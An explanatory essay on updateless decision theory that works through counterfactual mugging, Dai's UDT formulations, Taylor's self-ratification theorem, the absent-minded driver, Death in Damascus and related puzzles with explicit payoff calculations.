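# Why Updateless Decision Theory Is Preferred to Policies That Are Only Locally Optimal

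## Choosing an action and choosing a policy

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, the agent updates its beliefs based on what it has observed, then picks the act that looks best. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent instead chooses a whole policy, which is a plan for how to respond to each possible observation. It works out which policy had the best prospects before it observed anything, then takes the action that policy specifies, even if the observation makes that action look like a mistake.

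In everyday life, choosing an action and choosing a policy nearly always lead to the same act. They lead to different acts when something in the world depends on what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise, as happens when another party can predict the agent's behavior. Defenders of UDT hold that the agent should then stick to the chosen policy, but it is hard to justify this without assuming the conclusion.

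### The vocabulary

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. "Take an umbrella when the sky is grey, leave it otherwise" is a policy that covers two observations. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it takes any observation into account, for example a 30% chance of rain today. *Updating* means conditioning those probabilities on what the agent observes. A grey sky might raise the chance of rain from 30% to 70%. *Expected utility* is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of 5 for someone who assigns one unit of utility to each dollar. An updating agent conditions on what it observes, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under its new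 probabilities.

That still leaves open what to count as the outcome of an act. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by what they are evidence for. The two disagree in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, a case that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) takes from the older literature. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent treats its twin's move as beyond its influence. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. An EDT agent treats its own move as evidence of what its twin will do. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

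Two further rules concern beliefs about one's own location. Suppose that a sleeper wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and that on the second waking she does not remember the first. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more weight to worlds with more observers in one's situation. Heads gets a weight of ½ × 1 and tails gets ½ × 2, so when she wakes, the probability of heads is one third. The self-sampling assumption (SSA), in its narrowest form, keeps the probability of heads at one half and splits the other half between the two tails wakings.

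### Counterfactual mugging

The case that most sharply divides updating from updateless agents is *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), posted on the forum LessWrong. It describes an encounter with Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people reliably and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. (Nesov's version swaps heads and tails.) The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for the money.

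| Policy | After heads | After tails | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying is therefore far better under the prior. Once the agent has seen heads and updated, it assigns the tails column a probability of zero and chooses between losing $100 and losing nothing. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that in a version with smaller sums, CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay at this point, while a UDT agent pays.

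Nesov designed the problem to exclude the easy reasons for paying. An agent who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, and would then pay out of self-interest, but this agent learns of the game too late to sign anything. The deal happens only once, so the agent cannot pay to build a reputation. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch, but Nesov stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, so the agent cannot justify paying by supposing that another version of itself is collecting the $10,000.

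Commenters on the post disagreed at once. One argued that anyone who did not yet know how the coin had landed would want to be the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means paying when the time comes. Another replied that the agent already knows how the coin landed, and that handing over $100 does not change the chance of receiving $10,000. Both calculate correctly, but they disagree about which probabilities the agent should use when it acts.

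A policy can also affect which observation the agent makes. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a wealthy trading program and a researcher who can predict it. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, and will release it only if sure of payment. Once the virus is loose, paying loses less money than refusing, so a CDT agent would pay, and the researcher therefore releases the virus. If the program's policy is to refuse, the researcher doesn't release the virus, and the program actually ends up richer than one that would pay. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, an agent who pays after heads is $100 poorer than one who refuses, and nothing that happens later makes up the difference.

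### Dai's proposal

Later in 2009, Wei Dai turned the calculation by the prior into a general rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). Dai considers an AI that has access to its own source code, S, and to a string, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. The AI must return an output string, Y. Dai treats the world as a program that calls S as a subroutine, possibly in several places. Choosing Y determines what every call to S with input X returns, including any call inside a predictor that runs S. It also determines the output of any other subroutine that must logically give the same answer.

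The AI may not know which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list of programs P1, P2 and so on, with a utility function U over the ways they might run. For each possible output Y, the AI forms a probability distribution P_Y over combinations of execution histories E1, E2 and so on, one history for each program. It then returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

where the sum runs over all the combinations. No step in this rule removes the worlds that conflict with X. The AI can ignore a program that never calls it on X and does not depend on its answer in any other way, since no choice of Y makes a difference there. But it does not set that program's probability to zero and scale up the rest, as an updating agent would.

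Dai's model of counterfactual mugging is a program a few lines long. The AI starts with a balance of $100. If the coin is heads, the program calls S on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if the answer is to give. If the coin is tails, the program calls a prediction function, which estimates what S would return on the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would give. The AI's goal is to maximize the average of its balances after heads and after tails. With a perfect predictor, giving leads to balances of $0 and $10,100, for an average of $5,050, while refusing leads to $100 in both cases. The gap is again $4,950. Giving costs $50 in expectation, but it gains $50 for each percentage point by which it raises the chance of a favourable prediction. Giving is therefore better whenever it raises that chance by more than one point, so the predictor can be far from perfect.

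Despite its name, an updateless agent can still respond to evidence, as a second example of Dai's shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those left: 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. An agent that updates would give the same answers. What the AI states after two red balls has no effect on its score in runs that began differently, so the best policy overall is also the best response to each history taken alone. In counterfactual mugging, the answer after heads affects the payoff after tails, so the best policy overall is no longer the best response to each history.

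Dai left a large part of the design unspecified. The AI gets its distributions P_Y from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which stands in for a theory of how to reason about the outputs of programs one cannot fully compute. No such theory existed. Choosing policies in advance was also not wholly new. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier with advocating it in 1994 and cite related proposals by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in 2004 and by Meacham in 2010. Dai combined it with the idea that a choice fixes the output of an algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.

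### From single responses to whole policies

The rule of 2009, which later writers call UDT 1.0, has the agent wait for an observation and then choose its response to that observation alone. Put in terms close to those of Demski and colleagues, it reads:

π(o) = argmax_a E[u | π(o) = a]

Here o is the observation, a ranges over the actions available at o, u is utility, and π is the policy the agent will actually follow. The expectation E uses the prior. An updating EDT agent would use nearly the same formula, but would also condition the expectation on o.

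Optimising one response at a time can produce a worse policy than optimising them together, which Demski and colleagues illustrate with two buttons. The agent presses red or green, forgets which it pressed, learns that it is now on its second turn, and presses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing, so the best policy is to press green both times. But suppose the agent assigns probability q to pressing red on the other turn. Pressing red then has an expected value of 5q and pressing green 10(1 − q), so red is better whenever q exceeds two thirds. An agent with that prior presses red on both turns, and each press is the best response to the other. This happens because the agent observes something different on each turn. If the turns looked the same, one response would apply to both, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

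Dai had noticed the problem in the year after the first proposal. Dai (2010), in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, considered two copies of an agent that receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and that do well only if they return different outputs. Each copy can reason that the other runs the same code, but this does not tell it which output to return. Dai had assumed until then that the best overall strategy would emerge from choosing the best output at each input. The repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose the strategy directly:

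π = argmax_f E[u | π = f]

The variable f now ranges over entire policies. There are four possible policies for Dai's two copies, and two of them make the copies return different outputs. These two tie for best, and any fixed tie-breaking rule that both copies know will work.

In the formal restatement McAllister gives in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, UDT 1.1 differs from the first version only in the function that supplies the probabilities. That function originally took an input, an output and a set of histories, but in UDT 1.1 a complete mapping from inputs to outputs replaces the single input and output. A UDT 1.1 agent can therefore finish its calculation before any input arrives, and then only has to look up the output for the input it receives.

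Choosing a policy takes more computation than choosing an action. With two actions available at each of twenty observations, there are already more than a million policies to compare, and Demski and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent that chooses all its responses in one computation. UDT 1.1 still gives a clear standard of what would be best, since it defines the updateless policy as the one with the highest expected utility according to the prior.

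### What could count as a reason

That definition makes one argument for UDT circular. Soares and Fallenstein write that agents who select policies outperform agents who condition on their observations, because a policy-selecting agent can always act as if it had conditioned, but not vice versa. This is correct if expected utility is calculated from the prior, since the updating agent's behaviour is one of the available policies and the best policy must score at least as high. But the agent who has just seen heads is asking why the prior should still decide. Refusing is better by $100 according to its present probabilities, and replying that paying scores 4,950 by the prior assumes the standard in dispute.

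Perhaps the theories do not conflict, because UDT is about the best policy and CDT and EDT are about the best act. The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested something similar for the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. *Coherent Care*, a recent essay in defence of UDT, rejects this view, arguing that an agent is a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose, so a theory of isolated acts leaves out what makes it an agent. The essay also proposes judging a decision procedure by its average utility in a given problem. UDT does best on that test, but this favours UDT only for readers who accept the average over the whole problem as the standard, and an updating agent that has seen heads has not accepted it. The view that the theories do not conflict also has a practical defect, because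 an agent facing Omega must either pay or refuse, and the view says only that paying is the best policy and refusing is the best act.

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) shows that, in a broad class of problems, an agent that follows the updateless policy and reasons by CDT with SIA probabilities will find no single action in it worth changing. Other policies can pass the same test, and some of them have higher expected utility once the agent has made its first observation. A commenter on the post asked for a reason to prefer the updateless policy to those, other than that it has the highest expected utility when judged from the start.

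The commenter offered several reasons that do not depend on that score. An updateless agent is reflectively stable, meaning that it would have no reason to rewrite its own way of deciding if it could. It also would not hide future evidence from itself, as an agent might if it feared what it would do on learning the truth. The commenter also appealed to modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are equally real, and to many-worlds quantum mechanics. If the other worlds or branches exist, the commenter thought it parochial to judge from any standpoint that does not give all of reality equal weight. The commenter added that the updateless policy makes sense if self-location is not a sensible notion, meaning that nothing of value should depend on which place in the world is one's own.

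UDT is also simpler, because it applies one utility function with the same weight in every world. It carries over better to problems in which the agent cannot randomise its choice. The commenter pointed to work by Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein on this. The commenter called these only "okay reasons" and expected that there were other good arguments still to find.

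## Policies that approve of themselves and are still not the best

To test a policy, an updating agent assumes that it will follow the policy at every point, works out what it could then infer from each observation about its situation, and checks whether it would rather change any action. If not, the policy is *self-ratifying*, or *locally optimal*. The updateless policy is locally optimal in a large class of problems, but so are other policies, and one of them can be the worst available. If the agent cannot randomise, there may be no locally optimal policy.

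### Environments without memory

These problems are what Taylor, in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, calls memoryless Cartesian environments. The world starts in a fixed state s₀. In each state s, the agent observes o(s) and takes an action a, and the world then moves to a state s′ with probability t(s′ | s, a). This repeats until the world reaches a terminal state, which has a fixed utility. The agent has no memory, so its policy π depends only on its current observation. The probability that it takes action a when it observes o is π(a | o). Taylor assumes that the average number of steps in a run is finite. "Cartesian" refers to the assumption that it is possible to identify exactly where in the world the agent acts.

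The test of a policy uses three quantities:

- V_π(s) is the expected utility of being in state s and following π from there on.
- Q_π(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards.
- F_π(s) is the number of times the agent can expect to pass through s in one run.

An agent that observes o may not know which state it is in. Under SIA, it gives more weight to the states that it passes through more often:

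SIA_π(s | o) = F_π(s) if o(s) = o, and 0 otherwise

These weights don't have to add up to one. Dividing them by their sum would turn them into probabilities without changing which action is best. Taylor leaves them undivided so that the formula still works for an observation that never occurs under π. In that case all the weights are zero and every action ties, so the policy passes whatever it prescribes there.

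The policy π is locally optimal if, for every observation o and action a,

π(a | o) > 0 implies that a maximises Σ_s SIA_π(s | o) × Q_π(s, a)

The agent may therefore take different actions at the same observation, but only if they tie for best. The test follows CDT because Q_π evaluates changing one action on one occasion and following π for the rest of the run, even if the agent will see the same observation again.

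### Why the best policy passes

Suppose π fails the test. Then at some observation o, π sometimes takes an action b, although another action a has a higher weighted sum. Consider a policy that moves a small probability ε from b to a at o and is otherwise the same as π. Let D(s) be the rate at which expected utility from state s rises as ε grows from zero.

D(s) has two parts. If the agent observes o in state s, it now takes a a little more often in place of b, which contributes Q_π(s, a) − Q_π(s, b). Whatever it observes in s, it may also meet o later in the run, which contributes the average of D over the states that might come next. So

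D(s) = [Q_π(s, a) − Q_π(s, b), if o(s) = o] + Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) × D(s′)

where P_π(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under π. Replacing each D(s′) on the right by its own formula, over and over, adds one difference in Q for every later visit to a state that looks like o. Starting from s₀, the expected number of visits to s is F_π(s), and therefore

D(s₀) = Σ_s SIA_π(s | o) × [Q_π(s, a) − Q_π(s, b)]

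This equals the gap between the two sums in the test. The gap is positive because a has the higher sum, so moving a small enough probability ε from b to a raises expected utility. The agent can make this change because π gives b some probability. A policy that fails the test can therefore be improved, so the best policy passes.

A policy can pass the local test without being the best one. The test considers only small changes at one observation and uses the old policy's weights and Q values, which a larger change would alter. Taylor compares the situation to a team game in which each player's move is the best reply to the others' moves, though the team would do better if several players changed together. An agent can get stuck with a worse policy because improving it would require changing its responses to two observations at once. It can also get stuck at a single observation, if it meets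 that observation more than once in a run. Taylor was interested in the local test partly because it might lead to faster ways of finding good policies.

Counterfactual mugging fits the framework if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent that cannot tell it is a copy. The agent then hears the request for $100 in two states, each with weight ½. Paying loses $100 in one state and gains $10,000 in the other, for a weighted sum of $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. So a CDT agent with SIA weights pays, because it may be the copy. An agent certain that it is not a copy does not have this reason to pay. Taylor did not see how to extend the theorem to problems without these clean boundaries, such as one in which the agent simulates its own predictor.

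### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced one of the best-known problems of this type, which involves no predictor. A driver must leave the motorway at the second of two exits to get home. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. According to the Alignment Forum page *Absent-Minded Driver*, his two decisions are correlated only because his memory is poor.

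Let p be the chance that he drives on at any exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and passes both exits with probability p², so a trip is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he is at an exit. He reaches the first exit once per trip and the second p times on average, so their weights are 1 and p. Leaving gets him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for a weighted total of 4p. Driving on gets him 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p on average from the first exit and 1 from the second, for a weighted total of (4 − 3p) + p = 4 − 2p. The two actions tie when 4 − 2p = 4p, which again gives p = 2/3. When p is lower, driving on looks better, and when p is higher, leaving looks better, so no other policy passes. A driver who adjusts his plan a little at a time will move towards 2/3.

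Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox here because they calculated differently. A driver who has planned on 2/3 gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit. If he holds that number fixed while he reconsiders p for every exit, his expected payoff is 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p), which is greatest at p = 1/3. He seems to want a new plan, although he has learned nothing that he did not foresee. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), replied that he faces different considerations at the two stages but no inconsistency. A driver at an exit controls only what he does there. If b is his chance of driving on now and c is the chance he expects to use at the other exit, his expected payoff is

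(4b + 4c − 6bc) / (1 + c)

Aumann and colleagues require b to be the best choice given c, and b to equal c. Only 2/3 satisfies both conditions. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, call this the modified multiselves approach, because it treats the driver at each exit as a separate decision-maker who takes the others' choices as given.

This is the same test as Taylor's, and commenters on Taylor's post traced the general theorem back to the 1997 papers. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board likewise credits Piccione and Rubinstein with showing that a strategy that is best at the planning stage is also best at the action stage. Board also constructs a counterexample in which the points the driver cannot tell apart no longer fall into separate groups. Taylor's environments exclude such cases because each state comes with exactly one observation.

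In a LessWrong post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai asked why anyone needs the calculation at the exit, when the driver could recompute his original plan there and carry it out. One of Dai's guesses was that people feel the decision should take into account the probability of being at the first exit. The local test does use this probability, but when c = 2/3, the formula above equals 8/5 for every value of b, so the driver has no reason to prefer one b to another. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, objects that a driver who is indifferent between all his options has no grounds for being certain that he will use 2/3. Schwarz is right about the test, which only gives the driver no reason to abandon 2/3, but the driver's reason for adopting 2/3 came from the calculation at the start.

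Schwarz also claims, mistakenly, that no policy meets the two conditions if leaving at the first exit pays 1 instead of 0. Such a case would refute the theorem. But the weighted totals become 1 + 4p for leaving and 4 − 2p for driving on, and these are equal at p = 1/2, which is also the best policy as judged from the start.

### When several policies pass

The driver's problem has only one self-ratifying policy, so he can find the best policy using either standard. A small change to the two-button problem of Demski and colleagues shows how much the two standards can differ. The agent still presses red or green twice, with 10 for two greens, 5 for two reds and nothing for a mixed pair, but now the two occasions look exactly alike. If g is its chance of pressing green on each occasion, the policy's expected value at the start is 10g² + 5(1 − g)². If the chance of green on the other press is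 held fixed at g, pressing green now is worth 10g and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g).

| Chance of green | Value from the start | Green now | Red now | Does a CDT agent keep it? | Does an EDT agent choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes | No |

All three policies pass the local test. The mixture is the worst policy the agent could follow, since 10g² + 5(1 − g)² is lowest at g = 1/3. It passes because a small change makes no difference to first order at the bottom of a curve, just as at the top. Also requiring stability would rule out the mixture, because an agent that expects a chance of green slightly above one third will favour green and move further from the mixture. But it would not rule out always pressing red, because red remains the better choice as long as the chance of green stays below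 one third.

An EDT agent sees the same thing on both occasions, so it treats its present press as evidence of its other press. It therefore compares 10 with 5 and accepts only the policy of always pressing green. SIA and SSA agree here because the agent presses twice whatever it does. If the two occasions looked different, and the agent did not treat its press on one as evidence about the other, EDT could also accept always pressing red. A commenter on Taylor's post proved that the best policy also passes a test based on EDT and SSA, and gave the same warning about problems with several observations.

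This example gives a reason to prefer the best policy even if we don't judge policies from the start. At either press, an agent that always presses green can expect 10, and one that always presses red can expect 5. Green is better from every standpoint, and the CDT agent stays with red only because it can't switch to always pressing green with a single press.

A longer road produces a real conflict between standpoints. Suppose that there are three identical exits. Leaving pays 7 at the first, 0 at the second and 22 at the third, and driving past all three pays 2. If the driver drives on with probability p, a trip is worth

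7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³

The best policy is to always leave at the first exit, which is worth 7. It passes the local test because a driver who follows it knows he is at the first exit, and if he drove on, he would leave at the second and get 0. The policy p = ½ also passes, although it is worth only 6.5. Under this policy, the three exits have weights 1, ½ and ¼, so leaving scores 7 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 22 = 12.5. Reaching the second exit is worth 6 and reaching the third is worth 12, so driving on scores 6 + ½ × 12 + ¼ × 2, which is also 12.5.

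On reaching an exit, the driver expects 12.5 divided by the total weight of 1.75, or about 7.14, whereas a driver who always leaves expects 7. So the half-and-half policy is better than always leaving when averaged over exits reached, even though it is worse when averaged over trips. The averages differ because a trip that reaches the third exit counts three times in the average over exits but once in the average over trips, and only those trips can pay 22. The commenter on Taylor's post who asked for a reason to prefer the updateless policy had rivals of this kind in mind, and thought the disagreement over them reduced to the disagreement over counterfactual mugging.

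The policy p = 1/2 is less appealing than the figure of 7.14 suggests, because no driver can obtain that figure by switching to it. A driver who always leaves can only be at the first exit, and he would expect 6.5 if he switched to p = 1/2 there. A driver who already uses p = 1/2 expects 7.14 whether he drives on or leaves at this exit. Neither driver therefore has a reason to change policy once he reaches an exit. But if either could choose between the two policies before setting out, he would choose to leave at the first exit, because that policy makes more per trip.

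### When the agent cannot randomise

The proof of the theorem moved a small amount of probability from one action to another. An agent that must give one definite response to each observation cannot do this, and the theorem fails for it. Without randomisation, the absent-minded driver can either always leave, which is worth 0, or always drive on, which is worth 1, so the best policy is to drive on.

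Neither policy passes the test. A driver who always drives on reaches both exits on every trip, so at either exit he assigns each a probability of one half. Leaving now would then be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 he gets for driving on. But if he concludes that he always leaves, he must be at the first exit, and he should drive on so that he can leave at the second for 4. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this circle in their original paper. CDT recommends against whichever of the two policies the driver believes he follows. EDT recommends driving on, because leaving is evidence that he leaves at the first exit and gets 0, while driving on is evidence that he passes both and gets 1. The updateless agent also drives on.

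Schwarz says that Aumann and colleagues set the case aside as uninteresting, a response that neither he nor Piccione and Rubinstein found adequate. Most drivers could toss a coin, but it has to give independent results at the two exits. If a single toss decided what the driver did at both, he would either leave at the first exit or never leave, and he could do no better than always driving on.

*Death in Damascus*, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s, has the same structure, with a predictor in place of the forgetting. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will go to that city, so the agent survives only by being in the other one. Whichever city the agent chooses, the choice is evidence that it should have chosen the other. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021),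 score survival as 10 and death as 0, and assume that Death can predict the agent's probabilities but not the result of a random draw. Choosing each city half the time is then worth 5 and is both the best policy and the only self-ratifying one. Without randomisation, both policies are worth 0, so the best-policy standard gives no guidance either.

Bell and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy here is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is worth about 6.67, and it is again the only policy that passes the local test. If the agent cannot randomise, going to Aleppo is worth 5 and going to Damascus is worth 0, so Aleppo is the better policy. But an agent that expects to go to Aleppo also expects Death to be there, so it would rather go to Damascus and get 10.

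*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses cases like this against both standard theories. In one of the cases, the best action is causally dominated, meaning that some other action has better results whatever is true of the things the agent cannot affect. The paper proposes functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything that depends on that output. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent and a good predictor to two calculators that work out the same sum. Anyone who imagines one calculator displaying a certain answer imagines the other displaying it too. Likewise, an FDT agent that imagines going to Damascus imagines that Death has predicted Damascus. In the asymmetric case it compares 5 with 0 and goes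 to Aleppo. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage that such an agent needs no ratification test.

A defender of CDT can answer that Death has already picked a city, and that the agent in Aleppo is passing up 5 units. The same dispute arises in counterfactual mugging. In the cases without randomisation, however, the agent can find no policy that it will agree with at every point, so the demand for one can no longer count in favour of a rival to the updateless policy. The updateless agent also loses the theorem's guarantee, which held when it could randomise, that its policy would agree with its present judgement.

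Randomising does not always produce a policy that approves of itself. Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* describes a reading of the driver's problem that remains unstable even when the driver may mix his actions. That reading must differ from the one in Taylor's theorem, which guarantees a self-ratifying mixture.

### Whether a ban on randomising is fair to CDT

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that in at least one problem of this sort, forbidding an agent to randomise amounts to forbidding it to use CDT. The problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem that the philosopher Arif Ahmed calls Newcomb insurance. In the standard problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box that contains a small sum. A predictor puts a large sum in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. In the variant,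 the opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must also bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

| Strategy | Total if the prediction was one box | Total if the prediction was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
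| Take one, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the agent compares whole strategies by CDT. Whatever the prediction was, taking two boxes and betting "wrong" beats taking one and betting "right" by $50, and taking one box and betting "wrong" beats taking two and betting "right" by $50. That leaves the two strategies that bet "wrong", and the agent cannot settle on either. As it leans towards two boxes, it becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this, and the sure $75 from taking one box looks better. As it leans towards one box, the chance of $175 from taking two looks better.

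To work out what such a person would do, Neal imagines a display that shows the current choice, a button that switches it, and a timer that stops at an unknown moment. A person who follows CDT will keep pressing the button. When the timer stops, the display will show one box or two with about equal probability, although the person never decided to randomise. A rule against randomising would therefore rule out the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. Neal adds that no ordinary predictor could foresee the result, so the problem cannot arise with a predictor accurate enough to make betting "right" worthwhile. If the predictor instead ran a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts, the person might be the simulation. In that case, taking one box and betting "right" passes the local test and is worth close to $125, and EDT recommends the same choice. This agrees with Taylor's theorem,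 under which a simulated copy also counts as a place where the agent acts.

Neal makes the argument only for Newcomb insurance and leaves open whether it extends to other unstable problems. It is somewhat plausible for a human driver, whose hesitation might well make him drive on about two thirds of the time. But it depends on small disturbances, such as a stray thought or an uncomfortable chair, that vary between occasions. A deterministic program that reaches both exits in the same internal state will hesitate in the same way and take the same action at both. The ban on randomising only reflects what such an agent can do, and the updateless policy of driving on is still worth more than any other policy open to it.

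### What trial and error can find

Some agents choose by the local standard without any theory of rational choice. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the reward that follows each action in each state and comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues studied such learners in environments where rewards depend on both the learner's policy and its actions. One of their examples is a self-driving car. If it brakes cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it the same every day, but if they know that cars of its type are always cautious, they cut it off more often.

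Bell and colleagues proved that a learner of this type can settle only on a self-ratifying policy, which they call ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes the actions it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If it began to settle on a policy that included an inferior action, its estimates would come to reflect the difference, and it would move away from that policy. It never estimates what would happen if its whole policy were different.

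In one version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that always takes one box earns 10, and one that always takes two earns 5. But for any fixed policy, taking both boxes on a given occasion earns 5 more than taking one. Always taking both is therefore the only self-ratifying policy, so the learner cannot settle on the best policy, which is always taking one.

This result is compatible with Taylor's theorem because the two describe the predictor differently. In Taylor's framework, the predictor runs a copy of the agent, and the copy's choice counts as one of the agent's actions. With the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, taking one box gains 10 when the agent is the copy, because that choice fills the opaque box, and loses 5 when the agent is the real one. The weighted sum favours one box by 5, so only the best policy is self-ratifying. Bell and colleagues instead build the prediction into the rewards,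 where no single action of the learner can affect it. Whether the best policy is self-ratifying can therefore depend on whether the prediction counts as one of the agent's actions.

Even when the best policy is self-ratifying, a learner may settle on another. Bell and colleagues give the example of a coordination game with the same structure as the two buttons, but with payoffs of 2 and 1 instead of 10 and 5. The learner plays against an opponent who uses the same policy, and the same three policies are self-ratifying. As long as the learner plays the better move less than a third of the time, the worse move earns more reward, so the learner keeps learning to favor it.

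In their setting, a self-ratifying policy always exists if rewards and transitions change smoothly enough with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, a learner that always takes its highest-rated action, apart from a shrinking share of random trials, can never settle on an even mixture. By contrast, a softmax learner gives better-rated actions higher probabilities and gradually becomes less random. In thousands of simulated runs of the asymmetric version, it reliably found the 2/3 mixture if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem where such learners move away from the only self-ratifying policy, and proved that they almost surely never settle. In a form of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is penalized ten times as much as a win is rewarded, learners that mostly took their highest-rated action kept cycling between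 moves, and the cycles grew longer.

Bell and colleagues contrast their learners with earlier ones that assign a value to each whole policy. These earlier learners usually converge to the policy with the highest average reward among those they try. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare the 10 it earns by always taking one box with the 5 it earns by always taking two, and settle on one box.

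## Whether the conflict comes from updating or from beliefs about location

On the three-exit road, the half-and-half policy looked better at an exit than it did from the start, because a long trip passes more exits than a short one. The driver doesn't know which exit he has reached, so the conflict might come from his beliefs about where he is. With better beliefs, his judgement at the exit might agree with his judgement at the start. A puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh makes this explanation less likely, because it contains the same conflict even though everyone in it has a good memory and knows exactly who and where they are.

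### Ten people and a coin

Psy-Kosh wanted to show that a puzzle about copied minds did not depend on the copying. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a post on the same forum, restates the problem with ten people who all want to raise money for the same charity. They go to separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. The organiser makes one person, picked at random, a "decider" if the coin lands heads, and makes nine people deciders if it lands tails. Each person learns only whether they are a decider. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser makes a donation.

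| Answers | Donation after heads (one decider) | Donation after tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Split | Cannot happen | $0 |

Before the toss, a plan to say "yea" is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = $550 and a plan to say "nay" is worth $700, so the updateless policy is "nay". Suppose Charlie, one of the ten, then learns that he is a decider. The chance of this was one in ten after heads and nine in ten after tails, so he gives tails a probability of 0.9. If all the deciders say "yea", he expects a donation of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. If they all say "nay", he still expects $700.

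Both policies are self-ratifying, because split answers raise nothing. If Charlie expects any other deciders to say "yea", then saying "yea" is worth $910. Saying "nay" is worth 0.1 × $700 = $70, because it raises money only if he is the sole decider. If he expects the others to say "nay", then "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10. Each decider also expects more money if all deciders say "yea" ($910) than if they all follow the updateless policy and say "nay" ($700).

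Charlie had an even chance of learning that he was not a decider. He would then have given heads a probability of 0.9 and valued a policy of "yea" at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190. The average of $910 and $190 is $550, the policy's expected value before the toss. A decider who relies on the $910 leaves out the rounds in which he is not chosen to decide, and "yea" does badly in most of those, but he would reply that he is not in one of them.

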